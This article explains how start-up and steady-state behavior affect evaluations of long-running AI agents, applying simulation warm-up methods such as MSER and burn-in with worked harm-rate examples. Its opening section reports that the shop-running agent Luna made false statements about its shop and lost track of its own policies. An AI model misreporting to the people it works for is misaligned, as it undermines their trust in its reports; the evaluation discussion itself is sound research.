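# Start-up behavior and long-run behavior in evaluations of long-running AI agents

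## What a start-up phase and a steady state are

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and memory that let it act over many steps. Some agents now work for weeks or months, but evaluators often have to judge them from a much shorter period. A run is one uninterrupted stretch of operation, from a reset to a stop, and an agent may behave differently early in a run than later. The start-up phase is the early part of a run, in which behavior still depends on how the run began. If the probabilities of the agent's behaviors eventually stop changing with time, the agent has a steady state. Both ideas come from computer simulation, where analysts have studied since at least the 1970s how to handle the early output of a simulated queue or factory.

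### An agent that ran a shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's task was to open a shop in San Francisco, choose the merchandise and hire the staff. Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there, according to SFist (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also reports that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

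By August the problem was different. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna lost track of it and the lateness continued. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* partly attributes this to the employee handbook disappearing from Luna's working memory. After Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, Luna recommended dismissing the employee. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

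A tester who stopped watching after the first week would have known about the missing staff rota but not the missing handbook. However, this is only one shop, and its owners stepped in when things went wrong. Reports also differ on which models were used. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the OECD entry mentions both Anthropic and Google models. Nobody can tell from Luna alone how much of the change came from running time.

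### What changes while the weights stay fixed

An agent's behavior can change over a run even if its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same, because the weights are only one of the things that determine its next action. Anthropic describes its earlier shopkeeping agent, Claudius, as an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran for a long period with tools such as web search and email. Fortune (2026) describes Andon's businesses as teams in which a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. In such a team, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input.

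The most immediate change is in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once, because old text drops out as new text arrives. Mona, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the limited context window was the cause, because Mona had no record of past orders once they had left it. Her explanation, reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), is a guess rather than a test result.

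Stored memory does the opposite by bringing old material back. Dobson (2026) explains in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* that chatbot applications select summaries of earlier interactions and place them beside the current prompt. The application then appears to adapt to its user while the model stays the same. Files can have a similar effect, since an agent that writes a mistaken note on Monday may read it as fact on Thursday.

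The agent's surroundings also change. Luna could not have lost track of a handbook in its first hour, because no handbook existed yet. Over time, stock runs down, money runs out, and customers form habits. Supervisors form habits too. A manager who has checked fifty orders and found nothing wrong may approve the next one unread, so an error in it does more damage than the same error would have done in the first week.

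Mona's accounts show why these changes matter to an evaluator. About a month after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. According to Landymore, the people running the experiment hoped that set-up costs explained the gap. If so, the first month's results would not reliably predict the second's.

### Random processes and their averages

A random process is one that changes over time partly by chance. Glynn (2005), in *Initial Transient Problem for Steady-State Output Analysis*, uses X(t) for the complete state of the simulated system at time t, including events already scheduled. For an agent, X(t) would have to include the context, the memory, the files and the relevant part of the world. If the present state alone determines the probabilities of what comes next, the process has the Markov property, and if it also moves between distinct states,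 it is a Markov chain. Whether an agent has the Markov property depends on how much the analyst counts as its state. If a file from last week can still affect tomorrow's action, the current conversation is not enough, but the conversation and the file together might be.

The process has a steady state if the probabilities for X(t) approach fixed values, the probabilities for X(∞), as t grows. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, explicitly includes in the definition that this limit must be the same for every starting condition.

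Now let f(X(t)) be whatever the evaluator cares about, say the rate of harms per hour at time t. Its steady-state mean is

α = E f(X(∞)),

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways that chance could have gone. Nobody can observe X(∞) directly. What an evaluator can compute is the time average over one run of length t:

α(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ f(X(s)) ds.

In many processes, α(t) approaches α as the run gets longer. At any finite length, however, its expected value usually differs from α because the run started in an atypical state. Simulated queues and warehouses, for example, often start empty. The difference, Eα(t) − α, is called the initialization bias.

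An average over many runs differs from a time average. Law arranges the data in a grid where each row is a run and each column is a moment. Averaging along a row gives the time average for that run, and averaging down a column gives the expected behavior at that moment, for example in the third hour after a reset. The entries in a column are independent, but those in a row are not, because one customer's long wait makes a long wait likely for the next. Single runs can also mislead badly. In five simulated days at the same motor vehicle office, Law got average waits of 10.37, 2.17, 8.03, 7.93 and 1.83 minutes.

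More runs reduce that scatter but not the bias. A textbook chapter, *Statistical Analysis Techniques for Warmup Detection*, gives results from ten runs of a queue that starts empty, each covering only the first 20 customers. The average wait was 0.68, against a long-run mean of 1.63, and all ten runs fell below that mean. Glynn (1995), in *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem*, proved that if the analyst keeps all the early data, a few long runs are asymptotically better than many short ones for estimating the long-run mean. Analysts commonly leave a stretch of early data, called the warm-up period, out of the average instead.

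*Statistical Analysis Techniques for Warmup Detection* stresses that only the probabilities reach a steady state, and the system itself never does. A queue keeps filling and emptying. An agent in its steady state can still do something harmful, but the chance of that no longer depends on how long ago the run began.

A steady state may also fail to exist. *Finite-Horizon and Infinite-Horizon Statistics* (2006) describes a server who cannot keep up with arrivals, so the line and the average wait grow without limit. An agent that receives mail faster than it can reply would have the same problem. A long-run average can be stable even when the probabilities are not, and Haas (2020) defines the two kinds of stability separately in *Steady-State Simulation*. For example, an agent with more work by day than by night could have a constant weekly average while its hourly probabilities rise and fall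 indefinitely.

These definitions were developed for simulated systems, which an analyst can restart from an identical state thousands of times. They apply to language-model agents by analogy, and an agent-run shop with a lease and employees is much harder to restart.

### From start to stop, or in the long run

Law divides simulations by whether a natural event ends each run, and calls those that have one terminating simulations. For example, a motor vehicle office opens at nine, shuts its doors at five and finishes when the last customer leaves. The analyst wants to know about that whole day, so starting the simulation with an empty office doesn't distort the results. *Initialisation bias*, a teaching page on health-care simulation, makes the same point with a clinic that opens each morning. Starting the model empty is fine for that clinic, but wrong for a service that is always busy.

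A steady-state simulation has no natural end. Law gives the example of a planned factory that will run around the clock. Its owners want to know its hourly output after the workers have learned their jobs and the machines' early faults are gone. Haas thinks the long-run question is appropriate when a system has no natural stopping time, has no natural starting condition, and converges quickly. Such cases may be less common than they seem. *Types of Simulation With Respect To Output Analysis* describes finite-horizon studies as more typical in practice, and advises anyone who seems to face an infinite horizon to check whether a finite one would work.

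For agents, the choice depends on the deployment horizon, which is how long an agent will be used in practice before someone resets, replaces or stops it. A coding agent that shuts down after each task is like the motor vehicle office, while Luna, which has a three-year lease, is closer to the factory.

A test run over one time horizon can mislead when its results are applied to another. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all fifteen lost money, and that the model in first place, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. These results are a fair measure of performance over 77 hours but would be a weak guide to a year of trading, because a business that spends on its launch in the first three days has had little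 time to earn the money back.

### An agent that settles

An invented example puts numbers on the gap. A new agent causes 0.05 harms an hour until it settles, and 0.002 an hour from then on. Settling takes 20 hours on average and is equally likely at every moment until it happens, so the probability that the agent is still unsettled at hour t is e^(−t/20). This is a Markov chain with two states. The expected rate of harm at hour t is 0.002 + 0.048e^(−t/20), and adding that up from the start to hour T gives

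expected harms by hour T = 0.002T + 0.96(1 − e^(−T/20)).

The first term is the long-run rate multiplied by time. The second is the surplus from the start-up phase: an extra 0.048 harms an hour for an average of 20 hours, or 0.96 in all, however long the run lasts. Those 20 hours are also the agent's relaxation time, the time constant at which the slowest effect of the start fades. (For Markov chains with more states, Glynn (1995), in *Two Approaches to the Initial Transient Problem*, gets at the speed of fading through the "second eigenvalue" of the table of transition probabilities.)

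Suppose an evaluator tests this agent for 10 hours. The expected number of harms is about 0.40. Scaling that up a hundredfold predicts 40 harms in 1,000 hours, but the true expected number is 2.96. In Glynn's notation, α is 0.002, the expected time average over the test is about 0.040, and the initialization bias is the difference, 0.038. The bias fades slowly. After 1,000 hours the agent has almost certainly settled, yet the expected time average is still 0.00296, 48% above α. Averaging a hundred separate 10-hour tests would not remove the bias, because each test would begin with an unsettled agent, so the average would be a more precise estimate of 0.040 rather than of α.

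Predicting a short run from the long-run rate α alone leads to the opposite mistake, even when α is known perfectly. That rate predicts 0.2 harms in the first 100 hours, but the true figure is 1.15. In any run shorter than 480 hours (20 days), the start-up surplus makes up more than half of the expected harm.

The figure of 40 is right for one deployment, in which the operator resets the agent after every 10-hour shift and each reset returns it to the unsettled condition. In that case, 1,000 hours of work consist of 100 start-up phases at 0.40 harms each.

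If the two rates are swapped, so that the agent causes 0.002 harms an hour at first and 0.05 after settling, the expected total becomes 0.05T − 0.96(1 − e^(−T/20)). A 10-hour test then yields 0.12 harms on average. Scaling that up to 1,000 hours predicts about 12 harms, but the true expected total is 49.

| | Rate falls from 0.05 to 0.002 | Rate rises from 0.002 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, scaled up from a 10-hour test | 4.0 | 1.2 |
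| 100 hours, from the long-run rate | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 hours, true expected harms | 1.15 | 4.05 |
| 1,000 hours, scaled up from a 10-hour test | 40 | 12 |
| 1,000 hours, from the long-run rate | 2 | 50 |
| 1,000 hours, true expected harms | 2.96 | 49 |

The short test overstates the danger of the agent that improves and understates the danger of the agent that gets worse. The evaluator could hardly tell from a single test which agent they have. If harms occur at random, about two thirds of 10-hour tests of the agent that starts out dangerous would pass without any harm.

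### Four views on what to measure

One view, which comes from simulation practice, is that evaluators should discard start-up data and report the long-run rate, because the early output is "adversely contaminated by initialization bias" (Wang and Glynn, 2016, *On the Marginal Standard Error Rule*). Another is that they must count the start-up phase, because a harm in the first hour is as real to the person harmed as one in the thousandth. A more skeptical view is that a deployed agent never reaches a steady state, because its memory, tasks and surroundings keep changing, so there may be no long-run rate to estimate. The most practical view is that short tests are enough if developers release the agent in stages, monitor it and stop it when something goes wrong.

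## The view that start-up data should be discarded

Analysts who simulate a factory would like to start it in a typical state, but they don't know what that state is until the simulation has run, so most simulations start with the factory empty. *MSER-5Y*, a 2011 thesis by Yousefi, attributes the misleading early data to this gap in the analyst's knowledge. The real factory may be empty once in twenty years. If the simulation covers one month, the empty start affects the simulated average far more than it would affect the real factory's output, so analysts discard the early data.

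A test of an AI agent can have the same defect. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customer mail for two years. A tester runs it for two weeks, starting with no stored memory and an empty inbox because those conditions are easy to repeat. The first day is one-fourteenth of the test but less than one seven-hundredth of the planned service.

*Automating Warm-Up Length Estimation*, by Hoad, Robinson and Davies, lists five remedies for start-up bias, one of which is discarding data. The analyst can also start the simulation in a realistic state, combine a partly realistic start with a warm-up, run the simulation for so long that the early data hardly matter, or estimate the long-run mean mathematically from a short run. For an agent, a realistic start might mean copying in the memory and files of another agent already in service, if there is one. Discarding data is possible even when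 there is nothing to copy. The analyst has to discard enough to remove the bias without throwing away good data, because chance has more influence on an average of fewer observations.

### Welch's method

Welch's method, which dates from 1983, relies on repeated runs and a person's eye. Mahajan and Ingalls (2004), in *Evaluation of Methods Used to Detect Warm-Up Period in Steady State Simulation*, set it out in four steps:

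1. Run the system n times from the same starting condition, for m periods each. Write Yⱼᵢ for the result in period i of run j, such as the number of errors an agent made in its third hour.
2. For each period, average the results over all the runs: Ȳᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Yⱼᵢ.
3. Smooth these averages by replacing each one with the mean of itself and its w neighbors on either side. The window w should be at most a quarter of m, and it shrinks near the start of the run, where there are too few earlier periods to fill it.
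4. Plot the smoothed values, find the period L after which the curve looks flat, and discard everything up to L.

Averaging over runs removes much of the noise that would hide a trend in any single run. People can still disagree about where a curve becomes flat, so Mahajan and Ingalls asked 25 people to read their graphs and used the average answer.

The method is also wasteful when every run takes real time. Discarding a 20-hour warm-up from each of ten 100-hour runs loses 200 hours of data, while discarding it from a single 1,000-hour run loses only 20. White and Robinson (2010), in *The problem of the initial transient (again), or why MSER works*, consider repeated runs with deletion inefficient. However, one unlucky week can dominate a single run.

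### Choosing the cut-off by calculation

The marginal standard error rule, or MSER, replaces the eye with a formula that works on a single run. According to Yousefi, White and Minnox proposed the original version in 1994. Take a series of n observations and suppose the analyst discards the first d. Then

MSER(d) = [1/(n − d)²] × Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ_d)², summed over i = d + 1, …, n,

where Ȳ_d is the mean of the observations that remain. The analyst computes this for every possible d and chooses the one with the smallest value.

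The sum measures how widely the remaining observations scatter. Dividing it by n − d gives their variance, and dividing by n − d again gives the squared standard error of their mean, provided the observations are independent. The best cut-off therefore gives the narrowest ordinary confidence interval for the mean. Cutting an extreme early value greatly reduces the sum, whereas cutting an ordinary value usually raises MSER(d), because the divisor shrinks while the sum hardly changes.

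For example, suppose an agent makes these numbers of errors in twelve successive hours:

9, 6, 4, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0.

| Hours discarded (d) | Mean of the rest | Sum of squared deviations | (n − d)² | MSER(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.42 | 78.92 | 144 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 31.64 | 121 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 12.40 | 100 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 4.89 | 81 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 4.88 | 64 | 0.076 |
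| 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 49 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 36 | 0.079 |

The value is smallest at d = 3, and every cut-off beyond the table gives a larger one. The analyst discards the first three hours and reports 1.11 errors an hour instead of 2.42.

The rule can be too sensitive to single observations when applied to raw data. In 1998 Spratt suggested first averaging the data in blocks of five, a version called MSER-5. If each number in the example were an average over five hours, the same arithmetic would put the cut-off after hour 15 of a 60-hour run.

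### When the cut-off comes too late

Suppose the agent's errors fall by exactly one each hour, from 12 in the first hour to 1 in the last. With k hours left after the cut, the formula simplifies to (k − 1/k)/12. That is 0.99 for all twelve hours and 0.125 for the last two, the fewest the rule allows. Each further cut makes the remaining hours more alike, so the rule selects the latest cut-off it allows. The agent was still improving when the test stopped, and the data don't show where it would have settled. Hoad and colleagues therefore reject any cut-off in the second half of a series, and recommend collecting more data and trying again.

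The rule can also produce a late cut-off by chance. If the agent in the earlier example had made two errors in its last hour instead of none, its last two hours would have had the same error count. Their scatter would be zero, so MSER(10) would be zero and the rule would discard the first ten of the twelve hours. To avoid most such cases, Hoad and colleagues exclude cut-offs that would leave only the last few points.

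MSER-5 often chooses a late cut-off because values near the end of a series happen to be similar. Yousefi applied it to 1,000 simulated series from a queue whose server was busy 90% of the time, and in 360 of them the cut-off fell in the second half. When Yousefi restricted the search to cut-offs in the first half, only 6 series failed. Nearly all of the late cut-offs came from these chance similarities. A late cut-off is therefore a good reason to collect more data, but only weak evidence that the system has not yet settled.

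### Why MSER works, and how often

The usual explanation for MSER's success is that it approximately minimizes the mean squared error, which is an estimate's squared bias plus its variance. An analyst can't calculate this error without knowing the true mean. However, early observations that lie far from the rest increase the scatter in the MSER formula, so MSER(d) falls as the analyst removes them and rises again when further cuts leave too little good data. White and Robinson conclude that an analyst should aim for a small mean squared error rather than the most representative starting condition. Yousefi reports that Pasupathy and Schmeiser found MSER to be proportional to the mean squared error in very long series, even when successive observations depend on each other.

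Deleting start-up data does not always make an average reliable, though. Yousefi recounts that White and Robinson distinguish a system that is still in untypical states from an average that is still unreliable because neighboring observations resemble each other. In their queue, deleting data with MSER-5 removed the untypical states, but the average needed a much longer run to become reliable.

Hoad and colleagues tested the rule most thoroughly. They found 44 published methods and first eliminated those that would be hard to automate, including Welch's. They also rejected nine tests for the presence of bias, because the results kept switching between bias and no bias as the cut-off moved. Of the six remaining methods, they were left with MSER-5, because two others needed a very large number of runs, two consistently cut far too early, and one usually gave no result.

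They then built artificial series of 1,000 points by adding a known start-up disturbance to random data with a known mean. They varied the random data and the length, size, shape and direction of the disturbance across 201,600 trials. MSER-5 placed the cut-off in the first half of the series in 92.6% of trials, and in 77% of those it removed at least 90% of the bias. This last figure rose from 67% for single runs to 88% when they averaged five runs before applying the rule.

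MSER-5 did best when the series sat at the wrong level and then jumped to the right one. It did much worse when the disturbance faded exponentially, because the long tail of the fade disappears in the noise. The settling agent in the previous section produces both shapes. Its error rate jumps when it settles, but the jump comes at a different time in each run, so the average over many runs fades exponentially. For an agent like that, averaging the runs before applying the rule could blur the change that the analyst wants to find.

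Hoad and colleagues also tested MSER-5 on series in which the start-up phase never ended. Ideally it would have rejected all of them. It rejected 61%, not counting series that stayed at a constant wrong level, for which it usually gave a cutoff of zero. It accepted nearly 90% of the series with an exponential fade, but most of such a fade is over early. The constant wrong level is a more serious problem, because an agent that spends a whole test in its start-up phase may look settled.

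Discarding data can make an estimate worse. Mahajan and Ingalls simulated a workshop with five groups of machines that were busy about 90% of the time. In runs of 1,000 hours, none of six methods reduced both the variance and the mean squared error without requiring more data, and MSER-5 raised the mean squared error by 23%. In runs of 5,200 hours, MSER-5 lowered it by 29%. These figures come from only five runs at each length, but they suggest that the methods are least reliable when the evaluator has little data and needs them most.

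*Steady State Models and the Initial Transient*, a catalogue of warm-up methods, is more favorable to deletion in general. It summarizes White's 1997 tests on four kinds of queue, in which all four deletion rules did better than keeping all the data. But Awad and Glynn describe most existing rules as not robust, and Wang and Glynn constructed two fairly ordinary examples in which at least one variant of MSER misestimates the length of the start-up phase. Wang and Glynn recommend a much broader set of test problems. All of these tests used simulated systems or artificial data, so their results apply to language-model agents only by analogy.

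### Batch means and N-Skart

After choosing a cut-off, the analyst still has to say how precise the average of the remaining data is. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval usually gives too narrow an interval, because it assumes independent observations and successive hours of a single run are not independent.

The method of batch means divides the remaining data into long blocks and treats the average of each block as one observation. If the blocks are much longer than a typical bad spell, their averages are nearly independent. White and Robinson suggest 20 blocks. Suppose 1,000 hours remain after the cut, and the averages of 20 blocks of 50 hours have a standard deviation of 0.3 errors an hour. The 95% confidence interval is the overall mean plus or minus 2.09 × 0.3/√20, or about 0.14 errors an hour.

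These intervals are often still too narrow, especially when the series is short. Yousefi combined MSER-5 with 20 batch means on series of waiting times from the busy queue. When the procedure gave an answer, its 90% confidence intervals contained the true mean only 61% of the time with 10,000 waiting times and 87% of the time with 200,000. Yousefi's own version searches only the first half of the series for a cutoff and lengthens the blocks until their averages look independent. It always gave an answer, and its intervals contained the true mean 66% of the time with 10,000 waiting times and 85% with 200,000.

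Rare extreme values make it harder to decide how much start-up data to discard. Yousefi also tested MSER-5 on a strongly correlated series with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values occasionally occur. The method failed on 782 of 1,000 series with 10,000 observations each, and still failed on 526 when each had 200,000. An agent's financial losses could well follow a similar pattern, with many small losses and an occasional ruinous one.

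N-Skart, a more elaborate alternative, uses a test of randomness to find a cut-off after which widely spaced batch means no longer depend noticeably on each other or on the starting condition. It then adjusts the confidence interval for the remaining dependence and for skewness, which occurs when large deviations are more common on one side than on the other. *Performance comparison of MSER-5 and N-Skart on the simulation start-up problem* (Mokashi, Tejada and colleagues, 2010) found that N-Skart had less bias in most test problems and better confidence intervals in all of them. Tafazzoli, a co-author, had developed N-Skart, but Yousefi's results also show that plain MSER-5 gives poor intervals. An evaluator who needs only a cut-off could reasonably use MSER-5 for its simplicity, but one who has to promise that a harm rate lies below some limit needs a more careful method.

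### The average-reward objective

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, has its own version of this view. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under the average-reward objective, the value of a policy is

g = lim (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T → ∞,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Any finite early loss disappears from this average. Losing 1,000 units of reward at the start lowers the average by 10 over a hundred steps, by 0.001 over a million, and by nothing in the limit.

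The bias function keeps a record of what the average leaves out. If the process has a steady state, the bias of a starting state s is

h(s) = lim E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + … + (R_T − g)], starting from s, as T → ∞.

The term h(s) is the total extra reward or shortfall from starting in s instead of in the steady state. Over a long run of length T, the expected total reward is about gT + h(s).

The settling agent from the previous section is an example of this if we count harms instead of rewards. Its start-up surplus of 0.96 harms is the bias of the unsettled state, and the settled state has a bias of zero. For a long run that starts unsettled, the initialization bias of the average is approximately 0.96 divided by the length of the run.

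Another agent could have the same long-run rate but a bias of 960 harms. The average-reward objective would rank the two agents equally. A stricter criterion, bias optimality, breaks such ties by comparing the bias functions, but even a tiny improvement in the long-run rate still outweighs any finite reduction in early harm. Discounted objectives instead give early rewards more weight than later ones.

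In principle, an evaluator could estimate a language-model agent's bias by starting it many times in the same condition and adding up the harms in excess of the long-run rate. The runs must be long enough to find that rate, so this takes more compute than estimating the rate alone.

### Which agents the view suits

Discarding start-up data makes most sense for a service that is seldom reset and whose workload changes little. An agent that sorts a large company's invoices might qualify if it works for years with the same software, the same kinds of documents and a memory of limited size. An agent that starts afresh for each customer would not qualify.

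How long a run needs to be depends on the size of the start-up surplus. For the settling agent, the surplus falls to a tenth of the expected total only after 4,320 hours, or 180 days without a reset. If the surplus were ten times larger, that would take 1,800 days. An evaluator who deletes the early data without estimating the surplus can't know whether deleting them was reasonable.

The view also depends on the agent reaching the same steady state from every start, and on the test lasting long enough for it to get there. An agent that keeps changing may never reach a steady state. The view has critics even within the field of simulation, such as Grassmann, who argues that warm-up periods can do more harm than good.

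MSER also depends on the quantity of interest varying often enough to show a pattern, and serious harms may be too rare for that. Suppose an agent causes one harm in a 100-hour test, in hour 12. MSER-5 uses 20 five-hour averages, and here the third is 0.2 and the rest are zero. Cutting the series just after the third average leaves only zeros, so MSER(d) is zero, its lowest possible value. An evaluator who follows the rule therefore discards the first 15 hours, including the harm, and reports a rate of zero with a confidence interval of zero width. If the harm had occurred in hour 58, the cut would have come after hour 60, in the second half of the series, and the evaluator would have rejected the test as too short.

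## The view that the start-up phase must be counted

On this view, evaluators have to count the start-up phase because any harm a deployed agent does during it falls on real people. If an agent wipes a customer's records in hour 12, the customer is harmed even if the evaluation left out the first 15 hours of its test. Every deployed agent goes through this phase, usually starting with a page of instructions, a few files and no experience of the job.

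People hold this view for two reasons. Some want only the long-run rate, and keep the early data because deleting it can make the estimate worse. Others want to know how much harm a deployment will do, which even a precise estimate of the long-run rate doesn't measure.

### When deleting data makes the estimate worse

Suppose a queue has one server and room for 10 customers. On average, 0.8 customers arrive per minute and the server can serve 1 per minute, so the load is 0.8. An analyst watches for 1,000 minutes and uses the average number of customers present to estimate the long-run mean, which is 2.966. Grassmann (2009), in *When, and When Not to Use Warm-up Periods in Discrete Event Simulation*, calculated the error of that estimate for different starting conditions, using exact numerical methods rather than simulation.

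| Customers at the start | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0273 | 0.1703 | 0.17100 |
| 3 | −0.0064 | 0.1714 | 0.17147 |
| 5 | 0.0205 | 0.1727 | 0.17309 |
| Random, with steady-state probabilities | 0 | 0.1725 | 0.17247 |

The last row is equivalent to an infinitely long warm-up that takes no simulation time. This removes the bias completely, but the estimate is still slightly worse than if the queue had started empty. Grassmann found this so counterintuitive that he repeated the calculation by a different method, which gave the same result to six digits.

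To see why the start matters so little, split the mean squared error into its two parts, the variance and the squared bias. The start adds a finite total surplus or shortfall, B, which is the same quantity as the bias function in reinforcement learning. Spread over a run of length T, it contributes a bias of about B/T. The variance shrinks in proportion to the length of the run, as it would with independent observations, so it is about V/T for some constant V. Therefore

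mean squared error ≈ V/T + B²/T².

For the queue that starts empty, B is about −27 and V is about 170. At T = 1,000, the variance term V/T is 0.170 and the squared-bias term B²/T² is 0.0007, so the start accounts for less than half a percent of the error. Doubling the run halves the first term and quarters the second. Discarding the first 100 of the 1,000 minutes as a warm-up would remove that small share of the error but raise the variance by about a ninth, because less data would be left.

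The empty start beats a perfect warm-up because a perfect warm-up amounts to a random start, whose mean squared error is the weighted average of the errors from all the fixed starts. At least one fixed start must do as well as that average, and in this queue the best one is zero customers. The advantage is under 1%, so in practice the result shows only that a reasonable start needs no correction. Grassmann (2014), in *Factors affecting warm-up periods in discrete event simulation*, reaches the same conclusion for any system that starts in a typical condition.

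Grassmann's more intuitive argument is that a queue that starts empty will be empty again many times, and each time it starts over with the same probabilities. The stretch after the first empty moment is no different from the stretch after the tenth, so there is no reason to delete the first.

That reasoning fails for a condition that never comes back, and Grassmann accepts a warm-up in such cases. This applies to the settling agent, which never returns to its early rate of harm. If its harms occur at random, keeping all the data from a 1,000-hour run gives an estimate of the long-run rate with a typical (root mean squared) error of about 0.002 harms an hour, as large as the rate itself. Deleting the first 100 hours reduces the error to about 0.0015. So the statistical case for keeping early data is good for an agent that keeps returning to its starting condition, say because it clears its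 memory after each customer, but poor for an agent whose beginner's mistakes happen only once.

### Geyer on burn-in

In Markov chain Monte Carlo, statisticians build a random process whose steady state is the probability distribution they want to study, then record the values it visits. Many discard the early values as burn-in. Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, says this is unnecessary if the run starts from a reasonable point, meaning any point "you don't mind having in a sample". His main argument is that the bias from the start shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n. Making a run a hundred times as long therefore cuts the bias to a hundredth but the random error only to a tenth.

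Geyer's example is a process in which each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus random noise. He starts it ten standard deviations from its mean, and it needs several hundred steps to reach its normal range. The expected distance from the mean is 10 at first, then 9.9, then 9.801 and so on, which adds up to 1,000 standard deviations. Dividing by the number of steps gives the bias:

| Steps | Bias from the start | Typical random error |
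|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

After 10,000 steps, even this very bad start affects the result less than chance does, but 10,000 steps are about 100 relaxation times for this process. For the settling agent, 100 relaxation times would be 2,000 hours, or 83 days, and few tests of agents last that long. In a shorter test, the start could easily affect the result more than chance does.

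Cook points out in a blog post on the same practice that if burn-in ends at a point x, the chain continues exactly as if the analyst had started it at x. So burn-in is only one way of choosing a starting point, and Geyer thinks it isn't a particularly good one. He prefers to start each run where the last one ended. Someone evaluating an agent could do something similar by saving its memory, files and test environment at the end of one test and loading them at the start of the next.

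Building a typical start by hand is harder. A reader who commented on Cook's post warned that the most probable single point may not be typical, because a process that samples from a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions never goes near the peak. An agent's workplace has many dimensions too. An inbox of average size, an average budget and a complete set of up-to-date files may each be common, but a workplace with all three may be rare.

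### Many copies with the same start

Testing many copies at once evens out the luck of individual runs, but it does not even out a start that they all share. Suppose an evaluator runs N independent copies from the same condition and adds up their results. The variance of the total is N times that of one copy. The bias is also N times as large, which makes the squared bias N² times as large:

mean squared error of the total = N × variance + N² × bias².

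With Grassmann's queue, the squared bias overtakes the variance at about 230 copies. The average over 1,000 copies has a standard error of only 0.013 but a bias of 0.027, so the standard error would understate the evaluator's likely error.

A perfect warm-up starts to help much sooner than that. Grassmann puts the threshold at about two queues, but his calculation subtracts the mean squared error of the empty start instead of the variance in his formula. Using the variance raises the threshold to about three. The threshold is also higher if the copies affect one another. In his model of an illness that people catch from contaminated water, a warm-up can reduce the error once the population reaches five. If they catch it from each other, the population must reach 15, because each infection makes others more likely and the variance grows faster than N. Grassmann's copies are queues and patients,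 but by analogy, copies of one language model may be more like the second population, since they share weights and could make the same mistakes on the same day.

A common start makes a long-run rate harder to estimate, but it shows an operator what to expect just after a launch. If a company launches 1,000 settling agents on the same morning, it should expect about 719 harms in the first 24 hours, 250 in the next 24 and 109 in the 24 after that. The daily number then falls toward the long-run rate of 48. A company that hired enough people to handle 48 incidents a day would face fifteen times as many on launch day.

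### What resets do to a month of work

The second argument for this view, which does not depend on bias or variance, is that an operator who runs an agent for a month wants to know how much harm to expect. That depends on how often the agent starts over. The settling agent causes 0.72 harms on average in its first 24 hours. If the operator resets it every day and each reset returns it to its unsettled condition, it will cause an average of about 21.6 harms in thirty days, compared with 2.4 in a single 720-hour run.

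| Time between resets | Expected harms in 720 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35.2 |
| 8 hours | 29.9 |
| 24 hours | 21.6 |
| 3 days | 10.8 |
| 10 days | 4.3 |
| No resets | 2.4 |

Using the long-run rate of the settled agent gives a prediction of 1.44 harms in every row. That rate is correct for an agent that nobody ever resets, but the service run by the company with daily resets has a long-run rate of 0.030 harms an hour, almost all of it start-up harm.

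Which of two agents is safer can depend on the length of the run. Suppose the settling agent is compared with a steady agent that causes a constant 0.01 harms an hour. The steady agent's long-run rate is five times as high, but it is safer in any run shorter than about 120 hours. It causes 7.2 harms a month with or without daily resets, while the settling agent causes 21.6 with them and 2.4 without. An evaluator who reports only long-run rates would therefore steer the company with daily resets toward the more harmful agent.

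Counting the start-up phase doesn't always make an agent look worse. If the rate instead rises from 0.002 to 0.05 as the agent settles, daily resets reduce the expected harms in a month from 35 to about 16. The effect of a reset also depends on what it erases. If the agent's saved notes restore it exactly, thirty daily sessions are equivalent to one long run, and the agent whose rate falls as it settles again causes an expected 2.4 harms.

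Minitab's *Warm Up Time*, a help page for simulation software, likewise says that a system might not need a warm-up period if it really starts empty, as a new factory does on its first day. It still advises users to separate the early results from those at the busiest times.

The statistical term "burn-in" comes from electronics manufacturing. Geyer explains that many components fail quickly, so the factory runs them for a while and removes the ones that fail. This protects customers, but discarding an agent's early data doesn't prevent the harms it caused in that period. An operator could prevent some of them by letting the agent practice in a simulation of the business before giving it access to the real one. Sixty hours of practice would cut the settling agent's surplus from 0.96 harms to about 0.05, provided that it settled as quickly in practice as at work and that later resets returned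 it to its state after practice.

### Regret

Reinforcement learning has a measure that charges an agent for its early losses. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned over T steps and what the learner actually earned:

regret(T) = g\*T − E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

where g\* is the best achievable average reward per step. Early losses vanish from the long-run average but stay in this total.

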